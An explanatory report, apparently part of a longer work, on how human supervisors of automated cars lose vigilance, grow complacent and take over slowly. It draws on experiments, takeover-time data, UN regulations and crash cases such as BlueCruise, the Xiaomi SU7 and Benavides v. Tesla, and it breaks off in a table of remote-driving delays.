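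Making hazards easier to distinguish would help observers catch many more of them. If the observer's sensitivity were 4 instead of 2, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best strategy would catch about 80 percent of the rare hazards, with only 8 false alarms in 10,000 scenes. A designer could raise sensitivity by making the car's errors obvious, for example by showing the driver that the car has not detected the person ahead.

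### What declines during a long watch?

The same theory gives two explanations for Mackworth's result. An observer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1 catches 84 percent of the signals. She catches only 73 percent if her sensitivity alone falls to 1.6, or if her criterion alone rises to 1.4. False alarms stay at 16 percent of harmless events if her sensitivity falls, but drop to 8 percent if her criterion rises.

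The distinction matters because a tired visual system needs rest, whereas someone who has grown reluctant to report might respond to practice with more frequent signals. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. Over time people became more reluctant to report one, especially when larger discs were rare, but their overall sensitivity didn't change. So part of what looks like a vigilance decrement is probably the rarity effect, which appears gradually because people have to learn how rare the signals are.

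Other evidence favours a loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell over time in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many of these tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion can't reduce false alarms that are already near zero, so the standard calculation shows a loss of sensitivity even when only the criterion has changed. Their own experiment produced more false alarms by including harmless items that closely resembled the targets. When they calculated sensitivity using only the targets and these lookalikes, the apparent loss disappeared.

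People may also sometimes stop attending altogether. They look away, daydream or briefly fall asleep, and meanwhile they report nothing, right or wrong. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large experiment in a way that allowed for such lapses, and found evidence for lapses instead of evidence for declining sensitivity. This is the most worrying explanation for someone supervising a car, because a pedestrian in the headlights should exceed even a strict criterion, but the supervisor may not register her at all during a lapse.

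### Complacency and the second task

Automation complacency depends less on how long someone has been watching than on how much they trust the machine and what else they have to do. The classic experiment is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Participants used a simplified flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed.

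For some participants, the automation consistently handled either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with consistent automation detected about 33 percent of the malfunctions it failed to handle, compared with about 82 percent for those whose automation switched rates. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The rarity of failures can't easily explain this result, because some of the people with consistent automation used a system that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions. The time spent watching doesn't explain it either, because all the participants worked for equally long. And when Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks, people who only had to watch the gauges detected nearly all the failures, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

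In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

A driver using partial automation has, in principle, only one task, supervising the car, because the car handles steering and speed. The competing task is usually one the driver brings along, such as using a phone. The Tempe operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and complacency is a more plausible explanation for this than eyesight failing after 39 minutes.

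### Can looking away be rational?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) challenged this line of research in *Attention and complacency*, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time. If a gauge has been reliable for hours, it makes sense to look at it less often and spend the time on something that changes more.

If a fault shows on a gauge for 5 seconds and the operator's other duties allow only one brief look every 10 seconds, the operator will miss half the faults even with the best possible schedule. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator should look and show that the real one looked less often. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured detections but did not work out how often an ideal operator should look.

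Some researchers have tried to define how much monitoring is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulator. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so greater reliability did not justify fewer looks. But this result depends on how the model sets the penalties. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) took a simpler approach in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Verifying each diagnosis required checking certain readings, and the researchers counted how many of these the participants checked. Participants often skipped some, but those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more.

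Moray and Inagaki are right that a miss alone proves little about whether someone was monitoring well. This applies to cars too, where a supervisor has to check mirrors, side streets and displays, and may be looking somewhere sensible when something goes wrong elsewhere. Watching a video or reading messages is much harder to defend this way, because neither has anything to do with safety.

Still, looking at a phone may feel rational to a supervisor. If she has looked away a thousand times and nothing has happened, she has some reason to think it is safe. She also gets all of the benefit, while pedestrians bear much of the risk. A schedule for watching the road that works best for her can therefore be bad for everyone else, and her employer has good reason to override it.

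### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, explains why designers keep creating such jobs. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

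Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may control the process like a beginner. Something is usually wrong when the operator has to take over, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has no time for this.

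Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm should therefore do the monitoring, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not watch it effectively if it has worked well for a long time. Making them write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write numbers without noticing what they are.

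A more fundamental problem is that the operator has to check a machine that designers installed because it does the job better than a person. If the computer considers more information and works faster than she does, she can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

"Impossible" is too strong for what Mackworth found, since his volunteers still caught over 70 percent of the signals after two hours. But that rate is too low for a safeguard against hitting people. The rest of the argument does not depend on the half-hour limit. Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, concluded in *Ironies of Automation* (2017) that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved more than three decades later.

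Some of her advice applies directly to cars. She warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She wanted a reliable automatic response to any failure that allows only a few seconds to respond. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that they shouldn't build the process. At 45 mph, most silent perception errors allow only a few seconds to respond.

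### Hazard detection in a driving simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the vigilance decrement also occurs in automated cars, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Twenty-two people sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. Their only task was to watch for hazards that the automation might not handle. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also found the task demanding and stressful, which suggests they were not simply relaxing.

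Electronics360 reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent in a follow-up with 60 drivers, which also lasted 40 minutes. The hazards included cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions and stuck out into the driver's lane. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concluded that drivers were not staying alert, which partial automation requires them to do, and that the problem "gets worse as time passes".

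These experiments isolate vigilance quite well because the drivers had no phone and no other task. However, drivers may care less about missing a hazard in a simulator, where nobody can die. But the participants knew that hazards would come and met several within 40 minutes. The rarity effect should be stronger on a real road, where a supervisor might wait weeks for a hazard.

### What drivers do on real roads

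Field studies record what people do in their own time over weeks. They mostly count glances, hands on the wheel and other activities, and they rarely measure hazard detection because serious hazards are too uncommon.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave 20 drivers a car for about a month. Some had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which controlled speed and steered within the lane. These drivers were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small, but a change that builds up over a month looks much more like growing trust than a vigilance decrement, which develops within one drive and goes away with rest.

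*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT, 2021) reports a related pattern across 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Before switching it off, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did afterward. They did not compensate with longer glances at the road.

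In an earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They examined thousands of occasions when owners took back control, and judged the drivers fairly vigilant because they stepped in when the situation became difficult. But a study of interventions can't show how often drivers should have intervened and didn't. The Autopilot of the time also needed help regularly, which gave drivers frequent practice at catching errors. Both the rarity effect and complacency research would predict that this practice kept them attentive. If so, drivers could become less attentive as the system improves.

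Unlike these drivers, professional test operators have training, rules and an employer. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The operators said they learned from experience what their cars could and couldn't do, and adjusted their supervision accordingly. They also felt that they carried risks passed down from the rest of the industry. An operator who knows that the car struggles at one junction can watch more closely there, but she may also relax everywhere else, and the dangerous error may come on a stretch that has never caused trouble. Interviews can't show whether this happens, because operators can't report hazards they never noticed.

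### Cameras and attention reminders

Some cars with partial automation use a camera to detect inattentive drivers and warn them, as Uber's test cars did after the Tempe crash. Older systems only check for small forces on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while reading a phone. In 2024 IIHS gave 11 of 14 partial automation systems its lowest rating for safeguards, based partly on how well they monitored the driver and responded to inattention.

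Alerts change drivers' behaviour, though not always as intended. IIHS also reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel, and they learned how to keep the warnings from escalating. Some then went back to what they had been doing, so responding to a warning did not mean they were watching the road.

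*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with reminders on a Volvo test track. Seventy-six people supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limitations. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. They had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

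So the evidence supports using cameras and reminders to direct people's gaze, but not to make them recognise that the car has made a mistake. Directing gaze still helps, because nobody can react to a pedestrian while looking at a phone. In Tempe, an alert after three seconds of looking down would have sounded about three seconds before impact instead of 0.2 seconds. Cameras work well against long looks away like this, but are a weak defence against daydreaming or misplaced trust.

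### Second operators and shorter shifts

Uber went back to putting two operators in each car, but the second helps less if both tend to miss the same hazards. Two people in the same car are bored at the same time, talk to each other and have watched the same software perform well. Each may also rely on the other to watch the road. Parasuraman and Manzey found that a related problem, in which people accept a computer's faulty advice, affects teams as well as individuals.

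A second person can object when the first picks up a phone, so having two people should help keep the first person's eyes on the road. No field trial has established how much it improves test operators' hazard detection. The second person probably helps more by watching the road, where they may spot a pedestrian the first one misses, than by typing notes on a laptop.

The evidence for breaks is better, because Mackworth measured detection itself. Noyes, in a history of vigilance research, lists shorter working periods, breaks and feedback among the changes that improved the performance of Mackworth's volunteers. Most of the decline happens within the first half hour, so cutting a shift from eight hours to four without adding breaks would do little to prevent it. Uber's later limit of four hours behind the wheel may have reduced fatigue, but an operator could still spend most of that time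 past the point where Mackworth's volunteers had declined. Two operators who swapped seats every half hour would come closer to the breaks Mackworth tested, provided that the one in the passenger seat could rest.

Breaks will not do much about complacency, since an operator can trust the car just as much after a break. Giving operators something to do helps. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a computer simulation of the effect, treats returning control to the operator from time to time as a known way to prevent complacency. Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. A test operator could easily do this on a quiet part of the route, and it would also maintain her driving skills.

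Employers could also expose operators to hazards more often, at least in training. Bahner and colleagues' participants checked more after seeing the aid fail, and Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. Staging real failures on public roads would be dangerous, and Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy the operator's trust in it. A closed track or a simulator avoids the danger, but employers would have to repeat the training, because after a few weeks of uneventful driving operators will have learned again to expect no hazards.

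In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues against trying to overcome the limits of attention through training or willpower. He points out that even military personnel and experienced meditators have lapses, and wants designers to build systems around those limits instead. He is right about willpower, which also failed in Mackworth's laboratory, but he goes too far in rejecting training. Practice with automation failures improved checking in one experiment and detection in another, though it can't prevent every miss.

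## How long a takeover takes and how it goes wrong

Researchers usually measure how long a supervisor takes to regain control of a moving car with a single number, the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a button, even if that is the wrong response.

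### From the warning to a steady car

The driver has to notice the warning, look at the road, and move her hands and feet to the controls. She also has to understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then settle into driving normally. These steps overlap. For example, her hands can reach the wheel before she knows why she needs it.

The first three times in the table come from experiments that gave drivers 5 seconds' warning. Gold and Bengler (2014) timed drivers' eyes and hands, and *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) timed their braking. The last time comes from Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), who switched the automation off without warning in *Transition to manual*.

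| Step completed | Average time | Distance at 45 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.7 s | 14 m | 22 m |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 30 m | 47 m |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 41 m | 64 m |
| Steering steady again | 35 to 40 s | 700 to 800 m | 1,100 to 1,250 m |

The table has no row for understanding or deciding because no sensor records them. On these figures, a driver who brakes has about 1.4 seconds between first seeing the road and pressing the pedal to do both.

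A car braking at 7 metres per second squared also needs 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 70 metres to stop from 70 mph. A driver at 70 mph who brakes 2.1 seconds after the warning therefore stops about 134 metres from where it sounded.

### Five or seven seconds of warning

Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator, in a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes the car ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and a tone sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no warning. The analysis covers 28 of the automated drivers and 13 of the manual ones.

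| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First braking (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First steering (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who braked used about half of the two extra seconds before doing so, but the rest still helped. With 5 seconds' warning, the wreck is 167 metres away. A driver who brakes after 2.06 seconds has 98 metres left and needs 79 to stop, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared. A driver two standard deviations slower to brake has only 75 metres left and would hit the wreck at about 17 mph. With 7 seconds' warning, a driver two standard deviations slower than that group's average would still stop in time.

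The quality of the manoeuvres is more worrying than the timing. Peak acceleration, which combines braking and cornering, was two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving. Most drivers who changed lane did not look over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the next lane empty, and they accept that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions. In the 5-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

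Seven seconds has since become a common warning time in experiments, partly because of the study by Gold and colleagues. But their drivers who had 7 seconds of warning still manoeuvred more harshly than manual drivers who had only 5. An earlier experiment by Damböck and colleagues (2012) found no significant difference from manual driving once the warning reached 8 seconds.

Shorter warnings can leave drivers too little time to respond. Payre and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 2 seconds' notice, and they took 4.3 seconds on average to respond. In an experiment described by iMotions, a maker of research software, few drivers who had been watching a video could deal safely with a road hazard after 2 seconds' notice, while most could with 5 or 8. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) also supports earlier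 warnings.

### What makes takeovers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which comes closer to showing cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
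|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported, because it appeared under three methods of analysis. Drivers need time to put the device down and move their arms, which is a good reason to mount a screen on the dashboard if they are going to watch one at all.

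It is probably reasonable for drivers to take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so. With 20 seconds available, a sensible driver checks the mirrors and adjusts her seat before taking over. The same distinction may explain why age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though older people generally react more slowly. If most drivers are not responding as fast as they can, differences in how fast they could respond matter less.

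A low average takeover time is therefore a poor design target. Short times tend to come from emergencies, where people brake or swerve hard. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues with showing that longer warnings also improve performance. But Zhang and colleagues measured only time, and took the point about performance from earlier reviews.

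### The slowest drivers matter most

Suppose one warning design gives an average takeover time of 3.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and another gives 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If drivers have 5 seconds to take over and the times follow a normal distribution, about 1 driver in 30,000 is too late with the first design and about 1 in 16 with the second, even though the second has a faster average.

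Takeover times usually vary more when their average is longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread, so we can learn something about the slow drivers from the average. However, they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as someone asleep at the wheel, and that their results can't establish a safe warning time.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured the spread in takeover times directly. Twenty-six people rode in a simulated automated car at 70 mph with no emergency ahead. About a dozen times per drive, a voice asked them to resume control, but only when they felt it was safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the figures.

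| | Only watching | Reading a magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Range of the middle half | 1.63 s wide | 2.39 s wide |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

One of the roughly 300 takeovers took 25.75 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres. If the times of the people who were only watching had followed the lopsided log-normal curve often used for reaction times, about 1 in 100 would have exceeded 8.4 seconds, and the chance of a time as long as 25.75 seconds would have been less than one in a billion. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, since nothing forced these drivers to hurry. But a deadline based on the median and the middle half of the times would have been far too short for at least one takeover.

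Published averages also leave out the worst outcome, drivers who never respond, because those drivers have no takeover time. If 18 of 20 drivers respond after 3 seconds and the other two crash without reacting, the average is still 3 seconds.

### In control but not yet steady

Merat and colleagues studied what happens after the automation switches off. In their simulator, the car drove itself at 70 mph and returned control to the driver for a minute at a time. It did this every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds.

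Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds. Corrections then rose sharply, the car wandered more in its lane, and both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The researchers interpreted this as a lag of 10 to 15 seconds before drivers really resumed control.

That is much longer than the takeover times above, but the two results don't conflict. A driver can brake hard within 2 seconds and still not steer smoothly for half a minute. The lag isn't a reaction time, because nothing on Merat and colleagues' road required quick action at the moment of the switch. They report a comparison between early and late parts of the same minute, not with people who had driven by hand throughout. The 40-second figure therefore shows when steering stopped changing much, which may not be when it became as good as ordinary driving.

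When the automation switched off because drivers had looked away, their gaze remained unsettled for up to 40 seconds. It was steadier after regular, predictable switches. The difference in lane position was not statistically significant, so the evidence for worse driving is weaker than the evidence for worse attention. Still, the result suggests a problem with systems that switch off when drivers look away, because they return control when drivers are least ready to take it.

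### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. People in a simulator can't get hurt, which might make them slower to respond. They also know that an experiment will probably test them, which might make them faster.

The Southampton thesis tried to compare takeover times on the road directly with those in a simulator. Twelve drivers used Tesla's Autopilot on English motorways, and the same voice as in the simulator asked them to take over. Their median time was 3.08 seconds, against 4.56 in the simulator, and their slowest was 15.41 seconds, against 25.75.

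Takeovers took a second and a half longer in the simulator than in the Tesla, but much of that difference could come from how drivers switched the automation off. In the simulator they had to press a button on a tablet, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The road group had also taken extra driver training, and a safety driver sat beside them. The thesis reports a strong correlation between the two sets of times, but only after sorting each set from fastest to slowest, which makes almost any two lists correlate strongly.

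In both settings a takeover request came within 30 to 45 seconds of the last change of control, but a car owner on the motorway might go months without one. People took about a second less on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Published times may well be too short for a driver's first real takeover. The thesis also cites Google's 2015 figure of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, based on 272 events on public roads. Expecting trouble was those drivers' job, so the figure is no guide to how quickly a car owner will take over.

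The direction of an effect is more likely than its exact size to carry over from a simulator to the road. Holding a phone should delay takeovers on a real motorway too, though perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

### When nothing warns the driver

In the studies that tested it, drivers took an average of 0.58 seconds longer to take over without a takeover request. This figure understates how serious silent failures are, because the researchers timed takeovers from a visible event they had chosen and counted only people who responded. On the road, the driver first has to realize that the car will not respond to a visible hazard it appears to have detected.

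Taking over in time is hard even for drivers who are watching the road. In the Volvo test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. With so few drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from roughly 19 to 39 percent. The drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road before the car in front moved aside and revealed the obstacle, so they had already completed the early steps of a takeover.

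The drivers did not believe they needed to act. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, and conclude that the important part of a driver's engagement is understanding the need to act, not looking at the road or holding the wheel. Someone who has watched the car brake correctly many times sees an obstacle and expects the car to brake again.

A simple calculation shows the effect of a one-second delay. Suppose a car at 45 mph normally brakes for stopped traffic at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, so it has to begin about 67 metres away. Two drivers are watching throughout, and each takes 1.5 seconds to brake after deciding to act. The first doesn't trust the car and starts to react at 67 metres. That leaves 37 metres, which is enough to stop at 7 metres per second squared. The second waits one second to see whether the car will brake. That leaves her 17 metres, and with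 the same braking she hits the traffic at almost 29 mph.

Drivers have reason to wait that extra second. Braking for every obstacle the car is about to handle would make the automation pointless, and a driver can't tell whether the car will respond late or not at all until its response is already late. Victor and colleagues therefore want carmakers either to build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or to make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead.

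A very late warning helps a driver little more than no warning. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds and less than 4 metres before impact.

### What the rules ask of drivers

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment two years later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but except in a severe failure it must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins that manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

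For a predictable event, such as the end of the permitted road, the takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Stopping at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The car therefore needs information about the event more than half a kilometre ahead, and this will often have to come from a map because the sensors can't detect the event from that far away.

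The regulation's 10 seconds compares well with the evidence. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 is adequate. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers would have needed more than 10 seconds, but under the regulation the car would then have started to stop. The rule is weaker for a startled driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds, because the car can then hand over control even though she may need another half a minute to steer steadily.

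Rules on warning times don't help when the car hasn't recognised the hazard. Level 3 therefore depends less on quick human reactions, and more on the perception system being right, than its critics often suggest.

Few drivers are in this position so far. Mercedes and BMW have retreated from Level 3. The Chinese pilot cars described earlier run at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, and at that speed a car travels 222 metres in 10 seconds. China and the United States don't belong to the agreement under which Regulation 157 applies.

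Far more people use Level 2, where the driver has to catch failures without a warning. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires such systems to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to stop overstating what driver assistance can do. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard that would also require checks on the driver's hands and gaze. These checks should catch drivers on their phones, but they would not have caught the 21 people on Volvo's track, who had their hands and eyes where the rules require.

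### Ford BlueCruise: stopped cars at night

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in a lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stopped car on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and two people died. Both crashes happened in the dark, and the NTSB investigated them. The Mach-E drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways.

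BlueCruise tells drivers they may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera checks their gaze. The system's limits are less obvious to drivers. According to NHTSA, Ford designed the cruise control within BlueCruise not to respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 mph or more, to avoid false alarms. A driver who had often seen the car slow for moving traffic could easily expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

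It is harder to judge how much a better supervisor could have done. If an unlit car becomes visible in the headlamps 60 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 70 mph who needs 1.5 seconds to brake has 13 metres left and will hit it at almost full speed. To stop in time, the driver would need to see it from about 117 metres. In the Philadelphia case, the driver's condition is also in dispute, because prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. If the charge is right, her impairment explains the missed hazard even if automation had no effect on her attention, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to brake.

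### Xiaomi SU7: a warning seconds before impact

Three university students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, China. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. On 1 April, Xiaomi published a timeline based on data it said it had given to the police.

According to Xiaomi, the car was driving itself under supervision at 116 km/h. It had given the driver a distraction warning about 16 minutes before the crash and a hands-on-wheel warning about eight minutes before. At 22:44:24 it reported an obstacle ahead and began to slow. The driver took over at 22:44:25, steering and pressing the brake pedal about a third of the way. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h.

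If the timeline is right, the driver responded within about two seconds at most, at least as fast as the laboratory average. A two-second warning would have left too little room to stop. At its original speed of 116 km/h, the car would cover 64 metres in that time, but braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared takes 74 metres, even with no reaction time. With four seconds of warning, a driver who braked hard within about 1.7 seconds could have stopped. The log is too coarse to show whether the driver had two seconds or four.

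It also comes from the company whose product was involved. It doesn't show how early the car could have recognised the roadworks, which would be more useful to know when designing a warning. Xiaomi said the automatic emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so the driver could not rely on it as a backup at roadworks.

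### Benavides v. Tesla: who was in charge of the brakes?

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

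McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that this made him alone responsible, and pointed to its instructions that drivers must stay attentive. McGee told the court he had expected the car to brake if something was in its way. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged such expectations and had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

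In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It found that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and contested the verdict.

The jury's percentages, like the NTSB's ranking of causes in Tempe, are a judgement about responsibility. A driver searching the floor for a phone can't take over in time, so the crash was partly due to ordinary distraction. But his mistake about the brakes resembled the one made on Volvo's test track, and was more serious because he had switched off the protection he was counting on by pressing a pedal. He would not have learned that the pedal did this from Tesla's general instruction to pay attention.

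## Remote assistants who answer the car's questions

A remote assistant usually answers a question from a car that is stopped or moving slowly, whereas a driver who takes over has a few seconds to control a moving car. The assistant knows only what the car sends. When the software requests help because it can't resolve a situation, it has little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

### From question to answer

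The seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry described their remote assistance in letters, among them Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, for the self-driving truck company Aurora. The details vary, but a typical request goes like this:

1. The software meets something it can't interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure. The car slows or stops, or drives on if it can do so safely.
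2. The car sends a question or a proposed plan, along with video of the scene.
3. The company's system assigns the request to a free worker, at Waymo one with a certificate for that kind of question.
4. The worker looks at the scene, then picks an answer, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car's software checks the suggestion against its current sensor readings, and follows, delays or rejects it.

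The worker then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car in a different city.

The robotaxi developer Motional describes a car that encounters a blocked pick-up area. The car stops and sends its plan to a remote worker, who can approve it or suggest two lane changes to get around the blockage. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6 percent do. That suggests the software has become better at getting around them, but the total number of requests may not have fallen.

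Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and Waymo says in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. When a worker answers, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car that keeps moving at 25 mph covers 34 metres in three seconds, so an assistant can't save a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. Waymo agrees that these requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

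### Remote driving and transmission delay

In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates. According to experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator would assess the situation and send a stream of driving commands, which the car would carry out but could override. Once the car was past the difficulty, the operator would guide it to a safe state and ask it to resume driving itself.

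The connection delays every correction, because the operator sees where the car was a moment ago and each command takes another moment to arrive. If the car drifts, the operator may correct it, see no response yet, and correct it again, making the car swing too far the other way.

Suppose the delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction and the car is travelling at 45 mph. The car covers 5 metres between a pedestrian stepping out and the operator seeing it happen, and another 5 metres while the operator's brake command travels to the car. Those 10 metres are in addition to the distance covered during the operator's reaction time. If a driver in the car, braking at 7 metres per second squared, could stop just in time, a remote driver who reacted as quickly and braked as hard would hit the pedestrian at about 26 mph.

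The table converts the delays that the companies disclosed to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey into distances at that speed.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | 3.0 m |
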